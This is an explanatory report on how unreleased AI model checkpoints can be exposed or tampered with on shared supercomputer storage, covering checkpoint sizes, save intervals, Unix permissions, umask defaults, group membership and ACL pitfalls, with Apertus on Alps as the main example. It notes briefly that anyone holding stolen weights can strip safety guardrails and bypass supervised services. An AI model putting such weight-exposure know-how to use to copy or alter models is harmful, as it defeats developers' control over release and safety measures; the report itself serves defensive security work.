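# Exposure of AI model checkpoints on shared supercomputer filesystems

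## Checkpoints and the storage of a shared supercomputer

A large language model takes weeks or months to train on hundreds or thousands of processors working together. At that scale something breaks every few hours or days, so the training program regularly saves its entire state to disk as a checkpoint and, after a crash, continues from the last one. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that point in training. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who can read the checkpoint files can copy the model.

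Some AI models are trained on national supercomputers, where climate scientists, physicists and chemists run their own jobs and keep their files on the same storage. Several kinds of people may be able to read a model's unreleased weights there: members of the same project, other users of the machine, an intruder who has taken over an account or a computer, the centre's administrators, and anyone who can restore an old copy. Which of them can do so depends on file permissions, how far the storage servers trust the computers that connect to them, and how long old copies remain.

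Apertus, an openly published Swiss model, is an unusually well documented example. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using Alps, the main machine of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) give the engineers' account in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. Training the larger version took roughly three months of 2025 and over 6 million GPU hours, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) in the machine's main partition.

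### What a checkpoint contains

Training repeats one step, about 1.1 million times for the larger Apertus model. The program runs a batch of text through the model and works out, for each weight, how a small change would affect the error. That quantity is the gradient, g. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, does more than follow the latest gradient. For each weight it keeps a running average of past gradients, m, and another of their squares, v:

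m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) calculate in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* that, with β₁ at its usual value of 0.9, about half of m comes from the last six steps.

These averages make up most of the optimizer state, the extra numbers needed for training but not for running the finished model. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on faster checkpointing, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the weights in the 16-bit format that GPUs compute with, and 12 bytes per parameter for the optimizer state. Those 12 bytes hold the two averages, at 4 bytes each, and a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which keeps tiny updates from being lost to rounding. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore has 140 GB of 16-bit weights and 840 GB of optimizer state.

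| Part | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Full checkpoint with Adam | 14 | 980 GB |
| Extra average in AdEMAMix | 4 | 280 GB |
| Full checkpoint with AdEMAMix | 18 | 1.26 TB |

Real checkpoints take up close to 14 bytes per parameter. In *IO for Large Language Models and secured AI workflows*, Degremont and Dauchy (2024) recorded 4.3 TiB for a 340-billion-parameter model, or 13.9 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, uses a 912 GB checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model in its storage test, which is 13 bytes per parameter, or 14 if GB here means binary gigabytes.

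The table's last two rows are included because Apertus used the AdEMAMix optimizer instead of plain Adam. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of the gradients, with half its weight on roughly the last 6,900 steps. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that this average takes up as much additional space as the model itself, unless the user drops the faster average by setting β₁ to zero. Apertus kept β₁ at 0.9, so a full checkpoint of its 70-billion-parameter model should come to about 1.26 TB if the team stored every average at 32 bits. Other teams store less. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes averages of 2 bytes or even 1, which would reduce the Adam figure from 14 bytes per parameter to 10 or 8.

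The 140 GB of weights in the first row are enough to run the model. They are also enough to alter it, since people who adapt openly published models normally start from the weights alone. The optimizer state matters for resuming the original run without disruption. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of spikes and noisy updates without it. Resuming without it may still be tolerable. When Pagliardini and colleagues switched a half-trained model from Adam to AdEMAMix and started the new average from zero, the error rose slightly, then fell below that of the original run. However, they tested the absence of only one average, and a thief who had only the weights would be missing all of them.

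The optimizer files need as much protection as the weight files because, as *LLMTailor* describes them, they include the 32-bit master copy of the weights. A project that restricted access to its weight files but left its optimizer files readable would still expose the model, and in higher precision than the weight files contain.

On disk, a checkpoint is usually a directory of many files, because each group of GPUs writes its own share. Someone copying the model needs every share of the weights, but collecting them only takes time. At 10 gigabits a second, which many universities have, the 140 GB of weights takes under two minutes to copy and the full 1.26 TB checkpoint takes about seventeen. Links inside the machine are far faster. One more read of the files would not stand out, either. Coles and colleagues found that their software for reinforcement learning, a later training stage, made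 every GPU load the model separately from disk, causing thousands of simultaneous reads of the same 150 GB until they changed the software.

### Servers, client nodes and user numbers

No single disk can feed thousands of GPUs. Supercomputers use a parallel filesystem, storage spread over many servers that appears to every machine as one set of directories. Alps relies mainly on Lustre, an open-source system. IBM's GPFS, now sold as Storage Scale, is a common alternative. Braam (2005), in *The Lustre Storage Architecture*, divided a Lustre installation into three types of machine:

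- Metadata servers keep the directory tree: the names of files, their owners and permissions, and a record of where the contents of each file lie.
- Data servers hold the contents.
- Client nodes are the login and compute machines on which people work. They mount the filesystem, that is, attach it so that it looks like a local disk.

To read a checkpoint, a program on a client node sends a metadata server a request to open the file. If the user has permission, the metadata server returns the file's layout, and the client node fetches the pieces in parallel, directly from the data servers. Capstor, the large hard-disk system on Alps, has 80 data servers and six metadata servers, according to CSCS's *Alps Storage*. A smaller system, Iopsstor, uses flash drives and suits programs that make many small, scattered reads. The Apertus engineers stored their training text on flash and their checkpoints,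 which are written in long continuous streams, on the hard disks.

Users see this hardware as a few directories with different rules. CSCS's *File Systems*, the centre's current guide, describes three. Home is for source code and settings, and its 50 GB limit is too small for even the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. Scratch is fast temporary space, 150 TB per user by default, which the centre cleans automatically and does not back up. Store gives each project a directory where its members can read and write files, which the centre backs up to tape. Many centres also offer an archive for data that people want to keep for years and seldom read, but the guide mentions tape on Alps only for backups.

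Alps splits its compute nodes into logically separate platforms, including one for machine learning, one for traditional simulation and one for weather and climate. The platforms share the Capstor storage system, where every Alps user has a scratch directory. Coles and colleagues traced much of the early variation in Apertus's training speed to unrelated jobs on the shared filesystem. Preparing the Apertus training text also temporarily made the storage less available to others. This interference shows that separate compute platforms used the same storage servers, but it does not show who could open whose files.

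A shared supercomputer keeps users out of each other's files mostly by comparing ID numbers. Unix identifies each user by a UID and each group by a GID. The guide's example user, bobsmith, has UID 12345 and belongs to three groups, one per project. Every file has its owner's UID and one GID. When a user tries to open a file, the system compares these with the user's own UID and GIDs, then applies the file's permission bits. The exception is root, the administrator account, which has UID 0 and can normally do anything on a Unix machine. Every client node has its own root account, so the protection of files depends heavily on whether the storage servers accept what a client node reports about who is making a request.

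### How often a run saves

Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too seldom wastes the work that a crash destroys. Let δ be the training time that one save costs, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Writing then uses up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure arrives on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, which over the long run is a fraction T/2M. The sum of the two is smallest at

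T = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly formula, which *SPARe* (2026) credits to Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. It assumes that failures occur at random and that restarting takes little time compared with the lost work.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements from a training run on 504 GPUs. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds and failures came 56.2 hours apart, which puts the best interval between saves at 45 minutes to an hour. The team first saved every 2.2 hours, then every 81.5 minutes. At the shorter interval, saving and failures together took up 1.82% of the run, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%, so the exact interval matters little once it is roughly right.

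Apertus saved every 250 steps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that they chose this figure with the Young–Daly formula, from an overhead of "a few seconds" and a few hours between failures. In minutes, the interval follows from their other numbers. At full size, one step processed 16.8 million tokens, and each of 4,096 GPUs handled about 723 tokens a second:

16,800,000 ÷ (4,096 × 723) ≈ 5.7 seconds a step

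250 × 5.7 seconds ≈ 24 minutes

Earlier in the run the team used half as many GPUs and half the batch, so the interval would have been about the same. The 24-minute interval does not fit the stated inputs very well. A five-second save and one failure every five hours would give an interval of about 7 minutes. At that failure rate, a save would have to take nearly a minute to give 24. Perhaps the team used more cautious values or rounded generously. By the same formula, the longer interval would have lost them only about two per cent of the run, so they had little reason to be more precise.

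Coles and colleagues saved checkpoints asynchronously, so training continued, slightly slower, while the data was written to the hard disks. A program loses more time if it has to wait for the disks. Degremont and Dauchy found that their 4.3 TiB checkpoint held up the GPUs for 90 seconds because only a few nodes did the writing. In a simulation, they cut this to 16 seconds by spreading the work over 48 nodes.

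Larger training runs have to save more often because they fail more often. *SPARe* cites measurements showing that, for jobs with more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. According to the formula, quadrupling the number of GPUs therefore halves the interval between saves, if each save takes the same time. The schedule is based on how often hardware fails and doesn't take confidentiality into account. During any large run, the newest readable copy is likely to be only minutes or hours behind the model in training, so an intruder with access for one afternoon will find an almost current version.

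### How much piles up

The following figures are estimates based on the calculated checkpoint interval and size. One checkpoint every 24 minutes makes about 61 a day. A project that kept them all would add 60 TB a day at the standard Adam size, or 77 TB with the extra average that Apertus's optimizer requires. The current default scratch allowance of 150 TB would be full after two and a half days at the standard size and just under two at the larger size, though a flagship project may well get more space. Over 1.1 million steps, the larger Apertus run would have produced some 4,400 checkpoints totaling about 5.5 petabytes, or a twentieth of the 100-petabyte system that held them.

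A project saving checkpoints at that rate deletes most of them, but it has to keep some older ones in case it needs to go back. Late in the training of the smaller Apertus model, the team tried a faster 8-bit number format, saw the error climb after some 300 billion tokens, and returned to the point where the experiment had started. It could do that only because it had kept a checkpoint from then. The disk is therefore likely to hold several versions from different stages of training at any moment, each of them a working model.

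More copies appear after pretraining, the long first phase on general text, when developers train the model further to follow instructions and decline some requests. They try many variants at once, and each variant writes its own checkpoints. Coles and colleagues list the growing number of these files among the problems they still have to solve, and want something better than the improvised directory structures people use now. Their concern is keeping the files organized, but this also bears on exposure, because a project can hardly check the permissions on copies it has lost track of.

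### Who needs secrecy

Apertus's checkpoints needed little protection because its developers had decided to publish nearly everything, and did. The model's download page, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, offers the intermediate checkpoints as branches of the same repository. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, says they are released under a permissive licence along with the final weights. Someone who copied the files from Capstor in June 2025 would have had them about three months before they became free to download.

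Other projects have more to lose from a leaked checkpoint if they mean to offer their model only through a supervised service, because whoever has the checkpoint can bypass the main controls. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept in the Apertus report that anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safety guardrails away. They also did not try to harden Apertus against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because they leave that job to guardrails that the operator adds when the model goes into service. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those added guardrails. A pretraining checkpoint has no guardrails to remove, since safety training comes later.

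A leak also prevents developers from deciding whether and when to release a model. Before the release, the Apertus team tested the models by hand on subjects such as weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in languages with few speakers, and found nothing that would have justified a delay. If the results had been bad, the team could have held the model back, but nobody could have recalled a copy that had already leaked.

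If a company rents time on a public machine, a competitor could copy a model that took millions of GPU hours to train. Copied weights can also expose private training data, because language models can memorise passages word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered thousands of training examples from models by training them a little further, which anyone with the weights can do at leisure. Apertus carried little of this risk because it learned only from openly available text and its training method suppressed memorisation. The risk would be much greater for a hospital that trained a model on patient records, even if the hospital was publicly funded.

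Degremont and Dauchy make a practical case for tighter access. Their cluster is used to train large models and serves a wide community of users, and they describe a growing need for security on such systems. One of their complaints is that people who run automated tests from a shared account tend to leave file permissions more open than necessary.

People who argue for openness regard secrecy itself as the harm. Schlag (2026), one of the three leads of the Apertus project, calls open data and reproducibility "foundational to science" and objects that a few people behind closed doors decide how most models behave. In EPFL's announcement, Joshua Tan, who maintains a service that gives the public access to Apertus, compares public AI to highways, water and electricity. Intermediate checkpoints matter to this argument because outsiders need them to audit each stage of a model's development and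 see what a change in the training data did. The Apertus team's answer to the danger of removable guardrails is that it took precautions before training started, and filtered toxic text and personal details out of the data, so that safety would not depend on keeping the weights secret.

That answer is good but limited. Filtering did not make the model harmless. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 31.9 on HarmBench, which tests how readily a model complies with harmful requests (lower is better), and did worse than most other fully open models. More importantly, the open-science argument is about what the makers of a publicly funded model should publish. It gives a project that has decided not to publish, or has not yet decided, no reason to leave its checkpoints readable. Public funding does not settle the question, since it can pay for both an open language model and a model trained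 on patient records, and both may be stored on the same disks.

Even a fully open project, which may not mind who reads its checkpoints, needs to control who can change them, because a run that restarts from an altered file carries the alteration into all its later training. On Alps, every member of a project can read from and write to that project's directory on Store.

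## File ownership, groups and permission bits

A checkpoint file's permission bits determine which ordinary users can read it and which can change it. There is one set of read, write and execute bits for the owner, one for members of the file's group, and one for everyone else with an account, whom administrators call "others" or "world".

People usually write each set of three as one digit, the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 644 lets a checkpoint's owner read and write it and everyone else read it. Mode 600 lets only the owner do either. The bits work differently on a directory, as *Permissions and groups* explains for users of JASMIN, a British environmental data facility. Read permission lets a user list the names in the directory, write permission lets them add or remove entries, and execute permission lets them reach what is inside. A directory with mode 700 admits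 only its owner, and 770 also admits the group. Mode 775 admits everyone, but only the owner and the group can add or remove entries.

### What happens when someone opens a file

The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the system follows a path to a file. Suppose Anna has a checkpoint at /scratch/anna/run7/weights and Ben, another user, tries to open it. The system works through the path from left to right, and Ben needs execute permission on every directory along the way. If he lacks it on any of them, the attempt fails with "Permission denied" and the system never checks the file's permission bits.

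When a user can reach a file, the system applies only one set of permission bits. It uses the owner's set if the user's UID matches the file's owner. Otherwise, it uses the group's set if any of the user's groups matches the file's group, and the set for everyone else if none does. Mode 604 therefore lets everyone read a file except non-owner members of its group. Root bypasses this check, and an access control list can add exceptions for named users.

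Some users try to hide files in a directory with mode 711, which other people can pass through but not list. Anyone who knows the name of a file or subdirectory inside can still reach it, and names are easily exposed on a shared machine. The operators of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, tell their users that everyone on the system can see a job's name, the directory it started from and the command that submitted it, including its arguments. A researcher who passes a checkpoint's path as an argument therefore reveals that path to every other user.

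### Where a new file gets its mode and group

Few people choose a mode for each file. A program that creates a file normally asks for 666, which is read and write for everyone, and the system then removes whatever bits the user's umask contains. The manual page *umask(2)* works through the usual Linux value, 022:

666 = 110 110 110

022 = 000 010 010

result = 110 100 100 = 644

Directories normally start at 777, which the same umask turns into 755. Programs inherit the umask of the process that started them, so a training script launched from Anna's shell writes its checkpoints with her umask. The umask can only remove permissions. It doesn't affect existing files, and Linux ignores it in a directory with a default access control list.

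A new file normally gets the primary group of the user who creates it, which may have nothing to do with the project. Centres therefore put the setgid bit on project directories, so that new files inside them take the directory's group and new subdirectories inherit both the group and the bit. The bit appears as a leading 2 in octal and as an "s" in a directory listing. For example, project directories at CSC, Finland's national computing centre, show up as drwxrws--- or 2770.

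CSC's *How do the project and scratch file permissions work?* shows what happens when a folder lacks the setgid bit. A user creates a folder in a project directory with an explicit mode of 770, which leaves the bit off. A file created in that folder gets mode 660 and the user's personal group, which has no other members, so colleagues cannot open it. After the user adds the bit, the next file gets the project's group and everyone in the project can read and change it, but the older file keeps the personal group.

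At CSC, a missing setgid bit stops people from accessing files they need, but on systems where all users have the same primary group, it can give every user access, because group permissions apply to them all. The University of Geneva's Baobab cluster is one such system. According to a reply in its user forum, under the title *Some directory permission seem to change on their own*, the centre enforces mode 700 on home and scratch directories for this reason.

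### Moving and copying a checkpoint

Suppose Anna's checkpoint has mode 644 and lies directly in /scratch/anna, which has mode 700. Ben cannot get past /scratch/anna, because Ben is neither its owner nor in its group and the last digit of its mode is 0. Although the file's own mode would let anyone read it, only Anna can reach it. Anna then moves it to /scratch/shared, a directory with mode 775, to give it to a colleague. No permission bits have changed, but Ben and every other user of the machine can now read the model, because they can pass through every directory on the path and the last digit of the file's mode is 4.

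Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) relies on closed parent directories to protect files whose own permissions let anyone read them. According to LRZ's *Parallel File System (GPFS)*, new files get mode 644 and new directories 755, but no regular user can get past the closed home and scratch directories, which "act as gatekeepers". This protects the files only while they stay inside those directories, and one change to the top directory, perhaps to share a single plot, can open everything below it at once.

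Copying would have given Anna a different result from moving. A move within one filesystem changes only the file's path, so the file keeps its mode, owner and group. Between filesystems, GNU *mv* copies the file with these attributes and then deletes the original. An ordinary copy made with GNU *cp* is a new file, which gets the source's mode minus any permissions the umask removes. If a file with the target name already exists, the copy keeps that file's permissions instead.

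With a strict umask of 077, Anna's 644 checkpoint would therefore come out as follows:

| Action | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|
| Move, within or between filesystems | 644 |
| Ordinary copy to a new name | 600 |
| Copy with the option to preserve attributes | 644 |
| Ordinary copy over an existing file with mode 664 | 664 |

The last row matters for training runs that keep their newest checkpoint under a fixed name. If a script copies each new checkpoint over the file called "latest", that file can stay readable to everyone long after the team tightens its umask.

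Permissions can also be too restrictive. In an example from JASMIN's guide, a user called Fred moves a file with mode 600 from his home directory into a shared workspace, and his colleagues cannot open it. The file still belongs to the group "users", which contains everyone on JASMIN, so Fred has to change the group before adding group permissions. The guide warns that if he only added the permissions, anyone in "users" could edit the file. The workspace directory's mode of 2770 would prevent this in the example, but the file would be open to everyone in "users" if it were moved somewhere less protected.

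A wrong group can also hide a file only temporarily. According to *Klemming*, the storage guide of the Stockholm centre PDC, users should correct the group of files they have moved into a project directory, and the system also corrects it from time to time. A checkpoint with mode 640 and a personal group is private until the system changes its group, after which the whole project can read it.

It is safest to restrict access on the checkpoint's own directory. If Anna sets that directory to mode 700, it keeps the mode when she moves it, and other users cannot reach the files inside, whatever the files' own modes.

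### What centres set by default

At the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, users choose who can read their files by choosing a directory. OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* describes three work areas for most projects. Member Work has mode 700 and is for one person, Project Work has mode 770 and is for the project, and World Work has mode 775, so any user of the system can potentially read its contents. Projects under export control get no World Work area, which removes the easiest way to expose a checkpoint to all users by mistake. Projects that may involve health records or arms-related data use a separate filesystem. If users there change the mode of their home directory, the system resets it to 700.

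This is a good design because users can tell from a directory's name who can read its contents. It still depends on users not changing the permissions, and OLCF advises them to keep restricted data in Member Work with "the default permissions unchanged".

At CSCS, the number of people who can read a checkpoint tends to grow over time. New user folders are closed to other users and groups, according to CSCS's *Storage*. CSCS's *Machine learning platform* recommends keeping checkpoints in personal scratch on Capstor during a run, then using the project's directory on Store for results worth keeping. A team that follows this advice moves its most valuable checkpoints from a folder that only one person can read to a directory that every project member can enter.

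On LUMI, all members of a project can access its directories by default, including those on scratch and flash storage. Only the home directory is private. CSC has the same arrangement on Roihu, its current machine. CSC's *Roihu disk areas* describes the home directory as the only one that belongs to a user, and that directory's 15 GiB limit is too small for a large model's weights. Members can change the mode of a scratch subdirectory to keep other members out, but CSC advises them to leave it open so that colleagues can still access the data during a long holiday.

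Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) combines private and shared space within one project directory. NSC's *Who can access my files?* states that each member's personal area has mode 700 and that all members can read, change and delete data in the rest of the directory.

| Centre | One person by default | Whole project by default | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLCF | Member Work | Project Work | World Work, except for export-controlled projects |
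| CSCS | Home, scratch | Store | – |
| LUMI | Home | Project, scratch and flash directories | – |
| CSC | Home | Scratch and application directories | – |
| NSC | Home, personal area in the project directory | Rest of the project directory | – |

NSC's default umask is 002, which produces files with mode 664. Group members can write to these files, and all other users can read them unless directory permissions block access. Cenaero's *Umask* gives the same default for Lucia, a Belgian supercomputer, and calls the result "quite permissive". Lucia's default came with its operating system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.

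Several American centres are stricter. NERSC, the national energy research computing centre in Berkeley, gives 007 as the default umask in its *Unix File Permissions*. Virginia Tech's research computing group moved from 022 to 007 in August 2025, which ARC (2025) told users would make collaboration in project directories easier. The change gave group members write permission and removed everyone else's read permission. It applied only to new files, so older ones kept mode 644 unless their owners changed them. NASA's climate computing centre uses 077, according to NCCS's *User Directory Permissions*. NCSA's *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)* announces a change from 022 to 077 on Hydro, a cluster in Illinois, because users had been granting broad access without meaning to.

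| Umask | New files | New directories | Readable by, if the directories above allow it | Default at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | 664 | 775 | Everyone; the group can also write | NSC, Cenaero |
| 007 | 660 | 770 | The group, which can also write | NERSC, ARC |
| 022 | 644 | 755 | Everyone | LRZ |
| 077 | 600 | 700 | The owner | NCCS, NCSA |

None of these settings binds a determined or careless user, who can change the umask with one command. NSC also points out that programs can override it, for instance when someone unpacks a tar archive or runs rsync, a common copying tool, in its archive mode. (MIT's supercomputing centre closes this gap with a mask in the operating system's kernel.)

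Users also cannot assume that "scratch" means private. The University of Bern warns that its personal scratch space is not private by default. Cineca, the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, gives contradictory information in its guide *File Systems and Data Management*. The guide describes files on personal scratch as closed to everyone by default, but a few lines later lists them as public and read-only. A team should therefore inspect the modes of the actual directories before writing unreleased weights to scratch.

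### The project group as an exposure

A mode of 770 keeps out users outside the project group but gives everyone in the group equal access. Groups on research machines grow for reasons unrelated to checkpoints. A professor adds students to run jobs, and partners at another university join to prepare data. At CSCS, the leader and deputies of a machine learning project invite its members. Most of these people need computing time and many have no need for the weights, but membership in the project group gives them access to both.

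An intruder could also take over a member's account. If each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of an intruder getting at least one would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n members. That is about 10% for ten members and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is illustrative, but the number of members matters a great deal at any plausible figure. Choosing a target is also easy on LUMI, where every user can see the other users' names and project numbers.

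Belonging to more than one project can also expose files, because every program a user starts carries all of that user's groups. CSCS's example user, bobsmith, belongs to three projects, so any software he runs for one of them can read what the other two have opened to their groups. He can save files in the wrong place too, because on some Alps clusters the shortcut $STORE leads to the directory of a user's primary project, even when the job belongs to another. If bobsmith saves a checkpoint there while working for his second project, members of the first can read it unless its permissions exclude them. For deliberate sharing between projects, CSC is introducing dataset areas on Roihu that one project can write to and several others can read.

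Membership in a Unix group does not expire automatically, so a student who graduates stays in the group until someone removes them or closes the account. Removal may not take effect immediately. NAISS's *Storage*, a guide for users of Sweden's new national supercomputer, Arrhenius, explains that Linux sets a user's group memberships only at login. The guide mentions this to help new members who cannot get into their directory, but a session that is already open may also keep an old membership unless the storage servers check memberships separately. NAISS also leaves a former member's files in the project directory until the project leader decides what to do with them, and these may include checkpoints that nobody else remembers.

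Read permission does not control what happens to copies. If Anna lets the group read a checkpoint and a colleague copies it to personal scratch, the colleague owns the copy and can give it any mode. Anna can later revoke access to the original, but this does not change who can access the copy.

The usual remedy is a smaller group. At NERSC, a project's leader can create one inside a larger project. The centre's example puts two users, elvis and jimi, in a group called ejdata so that the rest of their project cannot see their files. A training team could do the same for the handful of people who run and evaluate the model. This also addresses CSC's point about holidays, which is serious for a run that may crash at night. Letting only one person read the checkpoint protects the weights, but then the run depends on that person to restart it. With a group of five, someone else can restart the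 run, and the other ninety-five members of the project still have no access.

### Write access and tampering

The defaults at NSC, CSC, NERSC and ARC also let members change each other's files in shared directories, so any member could plant an altered checkpoint for the run to restart from. A colleague's clean-up script with a wrong path can also accidentally delete the team's older checkpoints.

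Permission to delete a file comes from the directory that contains it, so making a checkpoint read-only does not fully protect it from tampering. If a checkpoint has mode 444 but is in a project directory with mode 770, another group member cannot edit it but can delete it and replace it with a different file of the same name. The replacement will normally have a different owner, which a careful team could notice. An edit to a group-writable file is harder to spot because it leaves the owner unchanged.

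Opening a private directory for reading can unintentionally let others change or delete its files. NAISS warns that this will happen if users open their personal area to the project without adjusting the umask and the existing permissions. The files inside already have group write permission, and only the closed top directory prevented other project members from using it.

A umask of 027 would suit many training projects better because it gives new files mode 640 and new directories mode 750, which let the group read but not write. NERSC lists it among the useful values, although none of the centres in the table above uses it as the default. Group members still need write access somewhere to work together on scripts and data, but checkpoints can go in a separate directory where only the account that runs the training can write.

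Centres object most strongly to world-writable files. NCCS asks its users to search for world-writable directories because any other user of the cluster could delete their contents, by mistake or on purpose. JASMIN forbids world-writable files, and its administrators may change the permissions back. However, JASMIN defines unsafe permissions in terms of damage, and its guide suggests modes 664 and 775 for sharing within a group, which let everyone on the system read the files. That may suit climate data, but a project with unreleased weights could expose its model by following this advice.

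### How people set permissions in practice

Computing centres publish the default permissions for new files, but very little evidence exists about what users do afterwards. The best count is an old one from Walker (2010), who in *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure* examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They were users of TeraGrid, a network of American research supercomputers at nine sites. The centre gave everyone a umask of 077, so a directory was open to a group only if its owner had deliberately opened it, which one user had done.

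Walker was designing a filesystem for private files and wanted to know how much researchers share files. He concluded that they share little while they prepare data, run simulations and analyse the output. Many of them also had accounts at other TeraGrid sites, so he considered the result valid for the whole project.

The result may hold for sharing, but it cannot be carried over to exposure. Walker chose this cluster because of its strict umask, and noted that at sites with more lenient settings the permissions would be no evidence of what users intended. The count therefore shows what happens when the default is closed. Users may not have wanted to share, or they may rarely change their permissions. With a umask of 077, either would result in closed directories. With 022, users who never change their permissions would leave nearly everything readable unless a directory above blocked outsiders.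 The count also covered group read and write permission together, so it may have missed people who had allowed only reading, and it did not include project directories, where people go to share.

The setting was also very different from a modern training run. All the files in that scratch space totaled 864 GB, less than one full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam. Walker posted the paper in 2010 but describes a TeraGrid of just over 100 teraflops, with petaflop machines still to come, so the count is probably some years older.

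No newer count of this kind seems to be public. Administrators could make one without much difficulty, because they can read permission modes without opening any files. They would have to check every directory in each file's path, though, because a simple tally of files with mode 644 would include files protected by a closed directory higher in the path, as at LRZ.

The centres' responses to the problem offer some indirect evidence. NCSA changed its umask because users had unintentionally granted access, and Degremont and Dauchy complained of shared test accounts with loose permissions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California went further and enforces permissions itself. In a September 2020 bulletin, Livermore Computing (2020) declared a policy of preventing "unintended sharing of user files". The centre monitors a list of directories, including the top-level directories of its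 Lustre filesystems, and removes all world permissions unless the user has a written and approved exemption, so a directory with mode 755 becomes 750. Home directories must be accessible only to their owners.

Once a user's top directory is closed to the world, the modes of the thousands of files below it no longer matter to outsiders, so the centre has to watch only one directory per user or project. This method also corrects the mistake whatever caused it, which a stricter umask cannot do. The bulletin gives no figures for how many directories were open before 2020 or how many have needed correction since. The rule leaves group permissions in place. In Livermore's example, the group has the same name as the user and presumably no other members, so 750 has the same effect as 700. For a directory that belongs to a large project, 750 still admits every group member.

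## Access control lists and sharing tools

Permission bits allow only one owner and one group per file. If Anna wants to share a checkpoint with Ben, who works on another project, she has to open it to everyone or ask for a new group that contains them both. An access control list (ACL) lets her add an entry for Ben alone. But the usual listing of the file's permissions then no longer shows who can read it.

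Lustre uses POSIX ACLs, named after a family of Unix standards, although the working group abandoned the draft that defines them. GPFS supports both these and the ACLs from version 4 of NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network.

### Named entries and the mask

Every POSIX ACL has an entry for the file's owner, one for its group and one for everyone else. These three correspond to the permission bits. An ACL that also names particular users or groups must have a mask, which caps what the named entries and the file's group can grant. According to the Linux manual page *acl(5)*, the system uses the first of these rules that fits the person opening the file:

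1. The owner gets the rights in the owner's entry, and the mask does not apply.
2. A named user gets the rights that appear in both their own entry and the mask.
3. A member of the file's group or of a named group gets access if one of their group entries and the mask both allow it.
4. Everyone else gets the rights in the entry for others.

For a named user, therefore:

effective rights = rights in the entry ∩ rights in the mask

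If Ben's entry says read and write but the mask says only read, Ben can only read.

Under the rules in *acl(5)*, the system checks entries for named users before entries for groups, so an entry that gives Ben no rights denies him access even if he belongs to a group that can read the file. The user guide from Tübingen ML Cloud, which runs a machine-learning cluster with Lustre storage, contradicts this. It says that users cannot exclude one member of a group this way, and must remove the group's access and add everyone else individually. Excluding a whole group is less reliable than excluding a named user, because some programs can drop their group memberships and so avoid the restriction.

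### A chmod that restores old access

The middle three permission letters in `ls -l` output normally show the group's permissions. Once a file has a mask, they show the mask instead. Using `chmod` to set group permissions then changes the mask and leaves the group's own entry alone.

Suppose Ben evaluates a checkpoint for Anna's project, llm01. Anna gives him an entry with read permission on the weights file, and lets him pass through the directories above it. When he has finished, she sets the file to mode 600, which looks like the end of his access:

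```
-rw-------+ anna llm01 weights

user::rw-
user:ben:r--     #effective:---
group::r--       #effective:---
mask::---
other::---
```

The first line comes from `ls -l` and the rest from `getfacl`, which prints the full ACL. Ben's entry is still there, but the empty mask blocks it. A month later, Anna wants her colleagues to be able to restart the run, so she sets the file to mode 640:

```
-rw-r-----+ anna llm01 weights

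user::rw-
user:ben:r--
group::r--
mask::r--
other::---
```

Ben can read the model again. Judging by the first line, the file looks readable only by Anna and her project, except for the plus sign, which also appeared in the earlier listing. The sign means that the ACL has more than the three basic entries. COSMA's *File system access control lists*, a guide to a British cluster, warns users to remember their ACLs because ordinary `ls` commands do not show them. The long listing does include the plus sign, but it does not show whom the entries name.

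Anna should have removed Ben's entry with `setfacl -x u:ben weights` when the evaluation ended. While his entry remains, adding one for someone else can restore his access, because setfacl normally recalculates the mask to make every entry on the file effective. Removing his entry would still have left the plus sign in the `ls -l` output, since the mask counts as an entry beyond the basic three for owner, group and others. `setfacl -b` removes everything beyond those three.

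Moving or copying a file can also change who can read it. The file keeps its ACL when someone moves it, or copies it with the option to preserve attributes, but only if the destination can store ACLs, which most of the NFS filesystems at LLNL cannot. The archive mode of rsync copies the permission bits but leaves out ACLs unless the user asks for them. Suppose a file's ACL gives Ben read access through a read-only mask and gives the file's group no access. The file's permission bits are then 640, so a copy made without the ACL removes Ben's access and lets the whole group read the file.

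### Default ACLs on checkpoint directories

A directory can have a second list, the default ACL, which new files and subdirectories inherit as their own ACL. Subdirectories also inherit it as their default ACL. It doesn't affect access to the directory itself. When a directory has a default ACL, Linux ignores the umask for new files, but the permissions that the creating program requests still limit the owner's entry, the mask and the entry for others.

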